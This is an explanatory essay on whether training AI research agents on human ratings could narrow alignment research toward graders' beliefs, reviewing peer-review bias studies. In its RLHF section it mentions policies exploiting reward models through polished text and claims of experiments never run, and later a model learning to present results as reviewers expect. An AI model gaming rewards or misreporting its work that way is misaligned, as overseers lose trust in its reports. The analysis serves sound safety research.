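# Will human grading push automated alignment research toward its graders' existing views?

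## How do human grades enter automated alignment research?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend and avoid harm. People did all of it until a few years ago, but AI agents, which are language models that can run programs, read the output and choose their next step, now do a growing part. In automated alignment research, agents propose ideas, run experiments or write up results, and people still grade much of their work. Developers could use those grades to train the next model to produce research that graders rate highly. If graders favour work that fits what they already believe, such training could narrow alignment research to their existing views.

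The plan to automate alignment research is older than the agents that now carry it out. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's work on aligning very capable AI, described training a roughly human-level alignment researcher and asking it to work out how to align superintelligence. The case for the plan relied on a claim he made on the 80,000 Hours podcast, that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research. If so, people can recognise good ideas they would not have had themselves, and a few people can direct a lot of AI work. One way the claim could fail is if their grades are biased.

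### What the agents do

In the January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*, Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote that the company's model Claude was writing almost all of the research code and running standard jobs, such as evaluations, mostly by itself. Claude was also doing most of the reading of transcripts, the records of what a model did in a test. Leike added that it had earned a passing grade in the alignment team's brainstorming interview.

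OpenAI's figures cover AI research in general, of which alignment is a part. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, put its agents' effort at 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that by November the agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. But more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September data involved at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

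### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

How developers can train an agent for a research task depends on how they can check the result. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) places tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, a distinction taken from Leike. A crisp task, such as writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and competent experts may disagree about it.

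Fuzzy tasks can be easy to grade. For example, nobody can write down the exact rule for whether a photograph shows a bus, but people judge it correctly. Fuzzy tasks become a problem when human judgement errs systematically. Bowkis and colleagues argue that mistakes on these tasks could pass review undetected and make a dangerous model look safe.

Alignment has more fuzzy tasks than research on making models more capable. A capabilities researcher can train a model and check whether its benchmark score went up. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model will do harm once people rely on it, which nobody can safely test by trying it. They use stand-ins instead, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then have to argue about what the results show. Some work that looks well defined also requires this kind of judgement. For example, an agent that probes a model for bad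 behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for and how to read an ambiguous transcript.

Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* divides research more finely, by how evaluators judge it. For "number-go-up" work, they check whether a metric improved. For normal science, they check whether a hypothesis fits the data or the mathematics is correct. For conceptual research, they have little to rely on besides thinking about it, and Carlsmith considers humanity's record of reaching consensus there much weaker. Much of alignment research counts as normal science under this scheme, which is a reason not to treat the whole field as a matter of opinion.

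### Training on ratings, step by step

For a crisp task, developers can reward a model whenever a program confirms the result, such as when code passes its tests. For a fuzzy task, no program can do this, so developers usually rely on human opinion instead. Human ratings therefore tend to become the training signal in the parts of research where there is least to check them against. The standard method for training on these ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has three stages.

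The process begins when a grader reads several proposals written for the same research question and ranks or scores them. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two PhD researchers each rate 2,000 machine-written ideas, five for each of 400 research requests, on a scale from −2 to 2. They wanted to capture personal preference, so the scale recorded how much the researcher liked each idea, and they kept each person's ratings separate.

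Developers then train a reward model to predict the graders' ratings. It takes in a proposal and outputs a score, and training adjusts it until its scores and rankings match the graders' as closely as possible. This saves human time because the trained model can score any number of new ideas. Gu and colleagues needed no further judgements from their researchers after this stage. But the model also picks up whatever regularities the ratings contain. It can learn signs of soundness or a preference for familiar methods, depending on why graders liked certain proposals. Training can't distinguish between the two, because the ratings are its only target.

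The last stage trains the policy, the model that produces the research ideas. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes every part of this stage for a system that uses citations in place of human graders. Its reward model, called the judge, learned from about 720,000 pairs of papers, matched for field and date, to predict which paper in a pair had more citations. The policy then reads a published paper and writes a group of follow-up ideas. The judge compares each idea with every other in the group, and an idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins.

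Suppose the policy writes four ideas and the judge compares each with the other three. If the ideas win three, two, one and none of their comparisons, their rewards are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which average one half. Training makes the policy more likely to write text like the two ideas above the average and less likely to write text like the two below it. The rewards depend only on how the ideas compare with each other, so training still favours the judge's top choice over the rest when all four are excellent or all four are poor.

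Unless something limits it, this process moves the policy toward whatever the reward model scores highest, including what it scores highly by mistake. Gu and colleagues list some features of research ideas that a policy might use to exploit such mistakes: polished descriptions, repackaged literature, and claims of finished experiments that nobody ran. A common limit, which Tong and colleagues use, is the KL penalty, a training term that penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting behaviour. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) The penalty compares the probability that the policy now gives to a piece of text with the probability that a fixed reference model, normally the policy before this training, gives to the same text. The penalty is large when the policy often produces text that the reference model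 would almost never produce. Developers set the penalty's weight: a high weight keeps the policy near where it began, with little extra reward, while a low one lets it move much further toward what the reward model scores highly.

The KL penalty slows good and bad departures from the starting model equally, whether toward an unusual idea that the model seldom produced or toward the graders' favourite method. Gu and colleagues also use a separate model to rewrite each idea in neutral wording before the reward model scores it, and a quality judge to deduct points for faults such as repeating existing work. These safeguards keep persuasive prose from earning reward, but they leave the researcher's preferences about content in place, because the system is meant to reflect them.

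### Four places where judgement enters

Human judgement enters automated alignment research when people choose directions, rate proposals, review finished work and design the benchmarks that agents optimise. Developers already train models on some of these judgements but have only talked about training on others.

People still choose the research directions. OpenAI states that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Bowkis and colleagues describe the same arrangement in the early stages of automation, and they expect people later to act more like a funding body that assesses what a grant produced. These choices shape the research immediately, because agents work on what people assign, but they do not change the model. Training models on these choices is so far only a suggestion. Leike writes that research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are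 worth pursuing, might become a bottleneck, but that Anthropic could probably make some training data for it.

Developers already train models on ratings of research proposals, though not specifically for alignment. The requests in Gu and colleagues' data range from machine learning to law. According to *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026), developers usually train idea generators on qualities that someone can judge immediately, such as novelty, clarity and feasibility. The paper uses predicted citations instead. For alignment, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, collected researchers' ratings of safety proposals to test models, not to train them. Those ratings could easily be used for training too, since a reward model learns from comparisons of the same form.

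It is less clear how human grades of finished work are used. Tong and colleagues mention earlier models that developers fine-tuned on reviewers' feedback, as part of research on using models to assess manuscripts. Developers could use grades more directly by rewarding an agent whenever reviewers approve of an alignment paper it has written. Bowkis and colleagues say that training on approval optimises research to appear correct to human judges, but they name no developer that rewards an agent in this way for its alignment papers, so for now this use counts as a proposal.

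Human judgement is easiest to overlook in benchmarks, because it reaches the agent as a number. Whoever designs a benchmark chooses what to measure, and that choice reflects a view of what alignment consists of. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, says that designing benchmarks and metrics is often the hardest part of empirical alignment research, and groups it with conceptual work, which lacks a checkable signal of progress. Benchmarks already steer agents. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents searched for training methods that raised safety scores, though the experiment did not train the agents on those scores. Training agents on such scores may not be far off. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, notes that some data companies sell tasks for automating AI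 research, and wants the safety community to build more benchmarks so that models improve at safety research just as quickly. Rubrics would also carry a grader's opinions to the agent. For areas without a natural metric, Leike suggests writing one, letting agents optimise against it, and revising it until it is hard to game.

Human judgement also enters through the ordinary training that every agent goes through before it does any research. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out that human judgements matter at every stage of that training, from curating data to auditing the result. They list biased and context-sensitive judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision. An agent may therefore lean toward what people like to read even if it never received a rating of an alignment proposal.

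### Paradigms, and why alignment has several

Other researchers usually share a grader's idea of good research. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave the word "paradigm" its modern sense of the assumptions, methods and standards of success that a group of researchers shares. Most scientists spend most of their careers on what Kuhn called normal science, which is solving puzzles within a paradigm. He thought this was productive because people who agree on fundamentals can study a problem in depth without debating those fundamentals again. But the standards for grading new work also come from the paradigm, so work that starts from different assumptions can look like bad research even to a careful and fair-minded grader.

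Kuhn also described fields that had no settled paradigm yet, such as optics before Newton, in which each school built from its own foundations. Alignment looks similar. It is a young field, and the systems that worry its researchers most do not exist, so no experiment can yet show which approach works on them. Researchers who expect present models to resemble future ones run experiments on present models. Others think empirical methods cannot solve the problem and put more weight on theory; Carlsmith reviews their arguments in an appendix and does not find them decisive. Outlooks differ even within Anthropic. Leike's essay is subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable", though he agrees that aligning models far beyond human ability is unsolved. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from an internal Anthropic document, has a gloomier title, though it accepts that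 most current language models are pretty well aligned. Most people qualified to grade alignment research have already taken a side in disagreements like these.

### Three links

The worry about human grading is a chain of three claims, and it fails if any one of them is false.

One claim is that graders are biased by their priors, meaning what they believed about the question before reading a proposal. If two proposals are equally good, biased graders give a higher rating to the one that fits their priors better. This bias is hard to establish because priors contain knowledge. A researcher who has watched a method fail five times, for example, has good reason to rate it lower. To push research toward graders' existing views, the bias also has to be shared, because averaging over many graders removes individual biases but not those they have in common.

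The worry about human grading also assumes that training amplifies graders' bias. People already judge human alignment research when they award grants and accept papers, and the field still has several competing approaches. Automated research would be worse off only if training on ratings narrows a model's output more than grant and paper decisions narrow human work. Rewarding a slight preference in every round of training might have this effect, though a KL penalty might limit it.

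The remaining claim is that convergence, the narrowing of a model's research toward the ideas and methods its graders prefer, does harm. The harm is small if the graders are right or can easily find out that they are wrong, but large if they are wrong about something that matters and give low grades to the kind of research that would have corrected them.

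## Do expert reviewers favour results that confirm their beliefs?

Expert reviewers tend to rate a study more highly when its results agree with what they already believe. This is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to credit evidence for one's own views and discount evidence against them. The best evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign reviewers to read versions of a study with the same methods but different results. If the groups' ratings of the methods differ by more than chance would explain, the results must be the reason.

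Most of these experiments are small. Some also test a different bias, a preference for positive results (such as a treatment that worked) over null ones. A reviewer with no opinion on a question can still find null results dull, so this preference would not by itself push research toward the reviewer's views.

### One study, opposite results

Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, sent a made-up manuscript to 75 guest reviewers of a journal that promoted behaviourist psychology. The manuscript tested whether rewarding children for an activity makes them less interested in it once the rewards stop, which critics of behaviourism believed and behaviourists denied. Some reviewers received results that supported the behaviourists, and others received the opposite results. Mahoney created the two versions by swapping the labels and data of two curves, so both reported an equally clear effect.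 A general preference for positive results therefore can't explain any difference in how reviewers judged them.

Sixty-seven reviewers replied. On a scale from 0 to 6, they gave the same methods an average of 4.2 when the results favoured behaviourism and 2.4 when the results went against it. Their average recommendation fell from accepting the paper with moderate revisions to rejecting it or asking for major revisions. They rated the relevance of the topic about the same in both cases.

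The manuscript also contained an accidental error, an impossible division of eight children into groups of three. Only 25% of the reviewers who agreed with the results noticed it, compared with 71% of those who disagreed.

About a dozen reviewers read each of these versions, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The confidence interval for the gap in methods ratings runs from 0.3 to 3.8 points. Mahoney also inferred the reviewers' beliefs from the journal they worked for. He had no comparison group of anti-behaviourists, so he could not rule out that the contrary result would have looked odd to most psychologists.

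Jonathan Koehler's 1993 experiments deal with both problems. According to *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blog post about the paper, he sent materials for one experiment to 195 parapsychologists, who study claims of extrasensory perception, and 131 sceptics. Participants judged a hypothetical telepathy experiment, and Koehler varied whether its design was good or bad and whether it found evidence of telepathy. Both groups gave higher ratings when the result matched their beliefs. Because the same positive result raised ratings among parapsychologists and lowered them among sceptics, this is some of the clearest evidence that prior beliefs themselves affect reviewers' judgments.

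Only 38% of the parapsychologists (roughly 74 people) and 30% of the sceptics (roughly 39) replied. *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) reports that the effect was stronger among the sceptics, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.10), so it is weak evidence that sceptics are more prone to it. The written comments showed a less clear pattern than the ratings. Most were negative, and the well-designed study did not receive significantly fewer negative comments than the badly designed one.

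In Koehler's other experiment, he gave 297 science graduate students weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues and then asked them to rate studies of those issues. According to MacCoun, the students gave higher ratings to studies that fitted their new beliefs, and this effect was larger among those with strong beliefs. The beliefs came from the experimenter, so the effect does not depend on years of loyalty to a school of thought. Kaplan (2009), in *Effect of Belief Bias on the Development of Undergraduate Students’ Reasoning*, summarises Koehler's explanation that scientists tend to assume a study was done properly when they agree with its finding and to be sceptical when they disagree.

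A larger experiment separates prior beliefs from a preference for positive results in another way. Hergovich, Schott and Burger (2010) had 711 psychologists each judge a short abstract about predicting 40 behaviours, such as how much alcohol people drink. The predictions came from either horoscopes or the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits. In the horoscope versions, the main astrological factors predicted either 15 of the 40 behaviours or only 2. The psychologists rated the research as better when astrology failed, so here they preferred the negative result.

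### Bias against a whole approach

A research proposal has no results for a grader to like or dislike, so what matters is whether the grader already has a view of the approach. Two experiments changed the approach and kept the rest of the text the same.

Resch, Ernst and Garrow (2000) sent 398 reviewers a short report on either an orthodox or an unconventional obesity treatment and received 141 usable reviews. The odds of a favourable rating for importance were about three times as high for the orthodox version, though the confidence interval for this ratio ran from barely above one to more than eight. Reviewers disagreed widely about both versions.

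*Bias in the evaluation of psychology studies* describes a similar test with 100 people who had a background in psychology. Half read an abstract that presented its findings as neuroscience, and the other half read a virtually identical one that presented them as parapsychology. Participants rated the neuroscience version as stronger, more valid and more reliable. The experimenters also measured participants' beliefs about paranormal phenomena. Among those who read the parapsychology version, people more sympathetic to such phenomena rated it higher. This links the ratings to individual beliefs more directly than Resch's experiment, which did not measure those beliefs.

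Expertise does not seem to solve the problem. A conference poster by Doebel and Hassani (2023), *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, compared undergraduates with psychological scientists. The scientists' beliefs influenced their evaluations more than the undergraduates' beliefs did, yet only graduate students and faculty could tell when an experiment's results were weak. It seems people can become better at judging evidence and still give too much credit to findings they expected.

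### A liking for positive results

The best-known experiment on medical reviewers provides less evidence about priors. Emerson and colleagues (2010) sent 238 reviewers for two orthopaedics journals a fabricated clinical trial that reported either a difference between treatments or no difference, and 210 returned a review. Of those who read the positive version, 97.3% recommended publication, compared with 80.0% of those who read the no-difference version. Reviewers of the positive version also gave the identical methods section a higher score (8.24 against 7.53) and found fewer of the planted errors (an average of 0.41 against 0.85).

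Science News' *Journal bias* reports a wider gap at one of the journals, 98% against 71%, so the gap at the other must have been smaller. The reviewers knew that a test manuscript might arrive during the year, but not which one. Emerson's experiment shows a preference for positive results, perhaps mixed with some confirmation bias. It did not compare reviewers who expected the treatment to work with reviewers who expected it to fail. The planted errors are still relevant because, like Mahoney's accidental one, they show that reviewers read a paper less critically when they like its result.

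Other studies suggest a smaller preference. Elson, Huff and Utz fixed their analysis plan in advance, ran a field experiment with dummy submissions, and found a small preference for statistically significant results. According to Discover, the few earlier experiments with similar designs generally found larger effects. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* covers real trials submitted to the medical journal JAMA. Positive trials were 1.36 times as likely to be published as other trials (confidence interval 0.99 to 1.88), and the difference was not statistically significant before or after adjustment for quality. This is a null result, but the interval does not rule out a bias of the size that Emerson found. The study also compares editors' decisions on different papers, so it cannot show how reviewers would have treated the same paper with a different result.

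Mahoney's experiment also suggests that reviewers care about more than agreement. Reviewers who received ambiguous results gave the manuscript even lower recommendations than those who read clear results against behaviourism. Their recommendations did not differ significantly according to whether the discussion section interpreted the ambiguous results in favour of behaviourism or against it.

### Bias and noise

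Confirmation bias is only one reason why grades vary, and probably not the largest. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (Ward, Jones and Bornmann, 2026) analysed 239,521 ratings that 12,649 experts gave to published papers on the platform H1 Connect. Differences between the experts explained more of the variation than differences between the papers. This may be partly because the papers had all been published, which leaves out much of the worst work. But Mahoney's reviewers also disagreed a lot. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, their agreement was 0.03 on methods and 0.30 on whether to publish, though they had expected about 0.7.

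Ward and colleagues also looked at biases with a consistent direction, such as those related to an author's gender or where in the world they worked. These explained less than 1% of the variation, which is reassuring about those biases, but the figure does not cover a preference for results that fit the judge's beliefs. Even a bias that small could matter for training if the graders share it, because averaging their grades would not remove it.

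The bias also depends on how strongly graders hold their views. In his review of the experiments, MacCoun concludes that it is robust among people with extreme attitudes but hard to reproduce among moderates. Graders who are undecided about a research approach would probably show much less of it than the approach's founders.

### The Bayesian defence

The reviewers may still have reasoned well. If a paper reports that horoscopes predict drinking, a psychologist has good reason to suspect a mistake, even when the methods look fine. Mistakes in research are common, and working horoscopes would contradict a lot of other evidence. *Acceptance of anomalous research findings* applies the same principle to medicine, arguing that an implausible treatment should need more evidence before anyone believes it has an effect.

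Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, makes this argument precise. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure of a hypothesis, H, and thinks a new study is equally likely to be sound or unsound. A sound study gets the right answer 80% of the time, and an unsound one 50%.

The reviewer can work out how often a sound study would confirm H. This happens if H is true and the study is right (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72), or if H is false and the study is wrong (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02), which adds up to 74%. An unsound study confirms H 50% of the time whether or not H is true. So if the study confirms H, the chance that it is sound rises from 50% to

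0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50) ≈ 60%.

A sound study contradicts H the remaining 26% of the time. If the study contradicts H, the chance that it is sound therefore falls to

0.26 / (0.26 + 0.50) ≈ 34%.

The reviewer has read the same methods section in both cases and made no error, yet trusts one study much more than the other. The size of this gap depends on how sure the reviewer was to begin with:

| Reviewer's confidence in H | Chance the study is sound if it confirms H | Chance the study is sound if it contradicts H |
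|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 34% |
| 60% | 53% | 47% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 34% | 60% |

This looks a lot like the experimental results. Koehler's students showed a larger effect when their beliefs were stronger, and his parapsychologists and sceptics tended to favour opposite results. We therefore cannot tell from a difference in ratings alone whether reviewers are protecting their beliefs or drawing a sensible inference from them.

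Some of the evidence is harder to defend. MacCoun separates the two parts of a Bayesian judgement, where H is the hypothesis and D the data:

p(H | D) = p(H) × p(D | H) / p(D)

The first factor on the right, p(H), is the prior, and reviewers can reasonably have different priors. The rest measures how strongly the data support the hypothesis. Reviewers should estimate this part the same way whether or not they like the result, but MacCoun thinks much of the bias in the experiments occurs here.

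The impossible group sizes that reviewers missed in Mahoney's manuscript were visible in both versions. A contrary result can justify a more careful search for mistakes, since in the worked example such a study has a 66% chance of being unsound. But a confirming study still has a 40% chance of being unsound, so it also warrants a careful reading.

Experiments by Charles Lord and colleagues also count against a purely Bayesian explanation. In 1979 they gave 48 students, half for capital punishment and half against, two fictitious studies of whether it deters murder. The students preferred whichever study supported their side, even when the experimenters swapped the studies' methods. MacCoun reports that in a 1985 experiment the bias disappeared when participants had to consider how they would have judged the study if it had found the opposite. Telling them to be unbiased did not help. Someone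 already reasoning as in the worked example would have no reason to change a rating after considering the opposite result.

MacCoun describes another defensible reason to treat two conclusions differently, which is that one mistake can be worse than the other. If accepting a false claim is nine times as bad as rejecting a true one, a reviewer should accept the claim only when at least 90% sure of it, because 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. An alignment researcher might reasonably apply this standard to the claim that a model is safe. However, it justifies only a stricter yes-or-no decision, not a lower score for the quality of the evidence, and a reward model learns from those quality scores.

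### When the prior is wrong and shared

Even a perfectly Bayesian reviewer can produce bad training data. Suppose the reviewer in the worked example grades each study by the chance that it is sound, giving confirming studies about 60 points and contrary ones about 34. If H is true, sound studies confirm it 80% of the time and average 55 points, while unsound studies confirm it half the time and average 47. In that case, the reviewer's prior helps sound work get higher grades.

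If H is false, sound studies contradict it 80% of the time and their average grade drops to 39 points, while unsound studies still average 47. The reviewer therefore favours unsound studies over sound ones, even though they reasoned correctly from their mistaken belief. A model trained on these grades would learn the same preference.

This does little harm if other reviewers start from different beliefs. Someone who is only 10% sure of H would give the opposite grades, so the bias would cancel out and every study would average 47 points, whatever it found. But the average would then no longer separate sound studies from unsound ones. If a thousand reviewers are all 90% sure of H, their average grades are the same as one such reviewer's, and their agreement could even look like a sign of quality. When Mahoney discussed training reviewers to be more consistent, he warned that they might agree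 perfectly because they had the same biases.

The reviewers could still discover their mistake. In the example, one contrary study lowers their confidence in H from 90% to 83%, and four independent ones lower it to 43%. HWS News' *Conflicting Evidence May Not Change Minds but Strong Evidence Can* (2025) reports that the psychologist Stephanie Anglin found people more willing to change their beliefs than earlier research had suggested, provided that the evidence was of high quality. Her participants were not expert reviewers, however. Human authors whose contrary paper is rejected can also send it to another journal, whereas a model trained on the reviewers' grades might stop proposing such studies, leaving the reviewers with no contrary results to learn from. It might also learn to present its results as the reviewers expect, much as employees in some economic models tell their managers what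 they want to hear.

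## Do expert reviewers penalise novel proposals?

Reviewers might mark down an idea for its novelty, meaning how far it departs from existing work, even if they have no opinion on whether it is right. This would be a separate problem from the confirmation bias that Mahoney and Koehler found. The evidence for a novelty penalty is mixed. In the best-known experiment, medical researchers gave the most novel grant proposals lower scores. But a study of 49 journals found that editors accepted novel papers more often, and AI researchers seem to like ideas that strike them as novel.

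The results of these studies differ partly because the studies cover different stages of research and define novelty differently. Most measure novelty as new combinations of existing ideas, which need not challenge a field's accepted views.

### Lower scores for the most novel proposals

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment inside a real grant competition at a US medical school. The school asked for research ideas on endocrine-related disease and received 150 short proposals, each by a single author. The experimenters recruited 142 of the school's researchers as evaluators and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each, which produced 2,130 scores. The evaluators worked alone, without knowing who had written the proposals, and rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10.

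Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in an article in the PubMed database, which held about 21 million articles. A professional librarian chose each proposal's keywords from the standard vocabulary for indexing medical research. A proposal with 12 keywords, about the average, has 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs. If six of them are new, its novelty is 6/66, or about 9%.

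They estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.7 points lower than the least novel one, after adjusting for the topic, the author's record and features such as length. But scores rose with novelty at the low end, and the drop came mainly from the most novel fifth of proposals. So the evaluators seem to have preferred moderately novel proposals.

This estimate is shakier than the size of the experiment suggests. The experimenters randomised who read each proposal, but they could not randomise how novel it was, so the result is a correlation. It also depends heavily on the adjustments. Without them, the gap shrinks to 0.25 points with a standard error of 0.20, which is not clearly different from zero. Because the adjustments required data on the authors, the estimate uses only 689 scores, all for proposals from inside the university. At about 14 scores per proposal, that is roughly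 50 proposals, a small sample for a claim about how science treats novelty.

Boudreau and colleagues suspect that experts misread new ideas by judging them with mental models built for old ones, but accept that very novel proposals might simply be worse on average. Evaluators disagreed no more about the novel proposals than about the others, so if the low scores were a mistake, evaluators largely shared it.

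Other grant programmes show a similar pattern. According to *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025), Veugelers and colleagues found a penalty for high-risk research at the European Research Council, and a study of a Swiss programme found that scientists whose work was more novel received lower ratings and fewer awards. One proposed explanation is that grant reviewers pay too much attention to feasibility and to what could go wrong.

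### Slow recognition after publication

*Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) tracks citations to about 660,000 articles published in 2001. The "bias" in its title is mainly that of citation-based measures of quality. The paper contains no reviews, although people often cite it as further evidence that reviewers dislike novelty.

Wang and colleagues looked for pairs of journals that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together. They gave a new pair more weight if other papers rarely cited the two journals alongside the same third journals, and added up the weights:

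novelty = sum over new pairs of (1 − similarity of the two journals)

One of their examples is a 2004 paper by Denk and Horstmann, who put a tissue-slicing machine inside an electron microscope so that the microscope could photograph a block of brain tissue layer by layer. The paper cited 19 journals, which make 171 pairs. Nine pairs were new, all linking a materials science journal to journals in fields such as neuroscience. The paper's score of 5.79 put it in the top 1% for novelty in its field. Papers with no new pair score zero, as 89% of papers from 2001 did.

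Over 15 years, highly novel papers were more likely than comparable papers without new pairs to be either very highly cited or rarely cited. Their odds of becoming one of the 1% most cited papers in a field were 57% higher, and their odds of ending up in the least cited tenth were 15% higher. When Wang and colleagues counted only the first two years of citations, highly novel papers were less likely to be among the most cited, but from the fourth year they were more likely to be.

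Much of the eventual recognition for highly novel papers came from other fields. Their odds of being among the papers most cited by other fields were 95% higher, but they had no significant advantage in their own field even after 15 years. A reward model trained on early citations, or on the opinions of the closest colleagues, would therefore tend to undervalue such papers.

Highly novel papers also appeared in journals with impact factors about 17% lower than the journals that published comparable papers. (A journal's impact factor is roughly the average number of recent citations to its articles.) Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that leading journals resist novel work. It could equally mean that researchers submitted their novel papers to less prominent journals, and data on published papers cannot distinguish between these explanations.

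### Journals that accept more novel papers

In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) analysed about 27,000 manuscripts submitted to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and to 47 physics journals. Two publishers shared their files, so the study could include rejections.

They also used pairs of cited journals, but measured how unusual each pair was compared with chance, not whether it was entirely new. They based a paper's novelty on its most unusual pairs and its conventionality on its typical pair, so a paper can score highly on both if most of its pairs are common and a few are unusual.

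The journals accepted 32% of the manuscripts overall. After adjustment for other features, acceptance was 5.9 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth than for the least novel fifth. Conventionality helped more, with acceptance 19.9 points higher for the most conventional fifth than for the least conventional. The editors of *Cell*, however, preferred less conventional papers. In general, manuscripts did best when they added something unusual to a familiar base, which fits the way scores rose and then fell in the medical school experiment.

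Most of the preference for novelty came from editors. Reviewers' recommendations hardly depended on novelty overall, though physics reviewers were 5.8 points more likely to recommend the most novel papers than the least novel ones. When reviewers were equally enthusiastic, editors still accepted the most novel papers more often, by 7.0 points overall and 18.1 points at *Cell*. Editors may want papers that make their journal stand out, a reason to favour novelty that people grading proposals don't have. Teplitskiy and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that reviewers don't heavily penalise novelty in finished papers, but only weak evidence that graders would favour it.

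The main weakness of their study is missing manuscripts. They usually took the references from a paper's published version, so a rejected manuscript could enter the analysis only if it was later published elsewhere. About half of *Cell*'s rejected manuscripts are missing as a result. If rejected novel manuscripts are less likely to be published elsewhere than rejected familiar ones, a journal could seem to favour novelty when it does not. Suppose a journal accepts 30 out of 100 novel manuscripts and 30 out of 100 familiar ones. If 40 of the rejected novel manuscripts and 20 of the rejected familiar ones are never published, the data will show acceptance rates of 30/60 = 50% for novel manuscripts and 30/80 ≈ 38% for familiar ones. Teplitskiy and colleagues think a severe distortion is unlikely, partly because novelty also predicted acceptance among *Cell* submissions for which they had the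 original manuscript.

Information Matters' *higher novelty longer handling process* (2022) summarises a study of some 700,000 publications in which more novel papers took longer to get through journals. This could be because reviewers resisted the novel papers, or just because unfamiliar work takes longer to check.

### AI researchers and novel ideas

The studies closest to automated alignment research ask experts to rate short AI research ideas, some written by a model. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one idea each, and had an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet write ideas on the same topics. They used a model to put all the ideas into the same style. Then 79 researchers reviewed the ideas without knowing where they came from.

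On a scale from 1 to 10, the reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The higher novelty did not lower the AI ideas' overall scores, which were about the same as those of the human ideas (4.85 and 4.68). Across all the reviews, the overall score correlated at 0.73 with novelty and only 0.10 with feasibility. These reviewers did not behave like the grant reviewers who supposedly worry too much about feasibility.

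These scores do not show that AI researchers reward novelty as such. The same person gave both scores, and people may call an idea novel because they like it. The rating scale encourages this, since a later review form by the same team, which closely follows the first, reserves the top novelty score for ideas that are "both innovative and impactful". All the ideas also concerned ways of prompting a language model, so none required reviewers to accept a very different approach to the field. The reviewers also often disagreed. When Si and colleagues split them into halves, the halves agreed on whether an idea belonged in the top or bottom quarter only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

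*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), a follow-up study, tested whether the ratings held up once the ideas were carried out. In it, 43 researchers carried out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ideas, each of which took about 100 hours. A panel of 58 reviewers, again without knowing who had the idea, then rated the finished papers. The average novelty score fell from 5.78 to 4.73 for the AI ideas and stayed at 4.9 for the human ideas. The researchers had changed experimental details such as datasets but not the proposed methods, so the drop came more from a change in the reviewers' judgement than from changes to the ideas.

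Novelty scores for proposals were almost uncorrelated with novelty scores for the finished papers, both for AI ideas (−0.02) and for human ideas (−0.08). Some of this must be noise, because there were few ideas and reviewers agree little with each other. Still, a reward model trained on novelty ratings of proposals would have learned very little about which finished papers experts would find novel.

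Scientists have good reason to make their proposals sound new. *How should novelty be valued in science?*, an essay in the journal *eLife*, describes a growing premium on research that funders and editors deem novel, and notes that proposals to the US National Institutes of Health now include a section on what is innovative about them. Funders and editors evidently don't think of themselves as penalising novelty, but they could still do so if the novelty they reward is a modest, well-explained departure from work they know.

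### Proposals, papers and who reads them

A model in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2021) perhaps best explains why grant and journal studies conflict. As Teplitskiy and colleagues describe it, even unbiased reviewers who value research that changes their minds can favour surprising papers and reject surprising proposals. A surprising paper includes results that can persuade a sceptical reviewer, but a proposal has none yet, so the reviewer still expects the idea to fail.

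A simplified example shows how the ranking can flip. Suppose that studies get the right answer 80% of the time, and that a reviewer thinks a risky hypothesis is 30% likely to be true and a safer one 60% likely. A confirming result then has these effects:

| | Risky hypothesis | Safer hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the study | 30% | 60% |
| Belief after a confirming result | 63.2% | 85.7% |
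| Change in belief | 33.2 points | 25.7 points |
| Chance of a confirming result | 38% | 56% |
| Chance × change | 12.6 points | 14.4 points |

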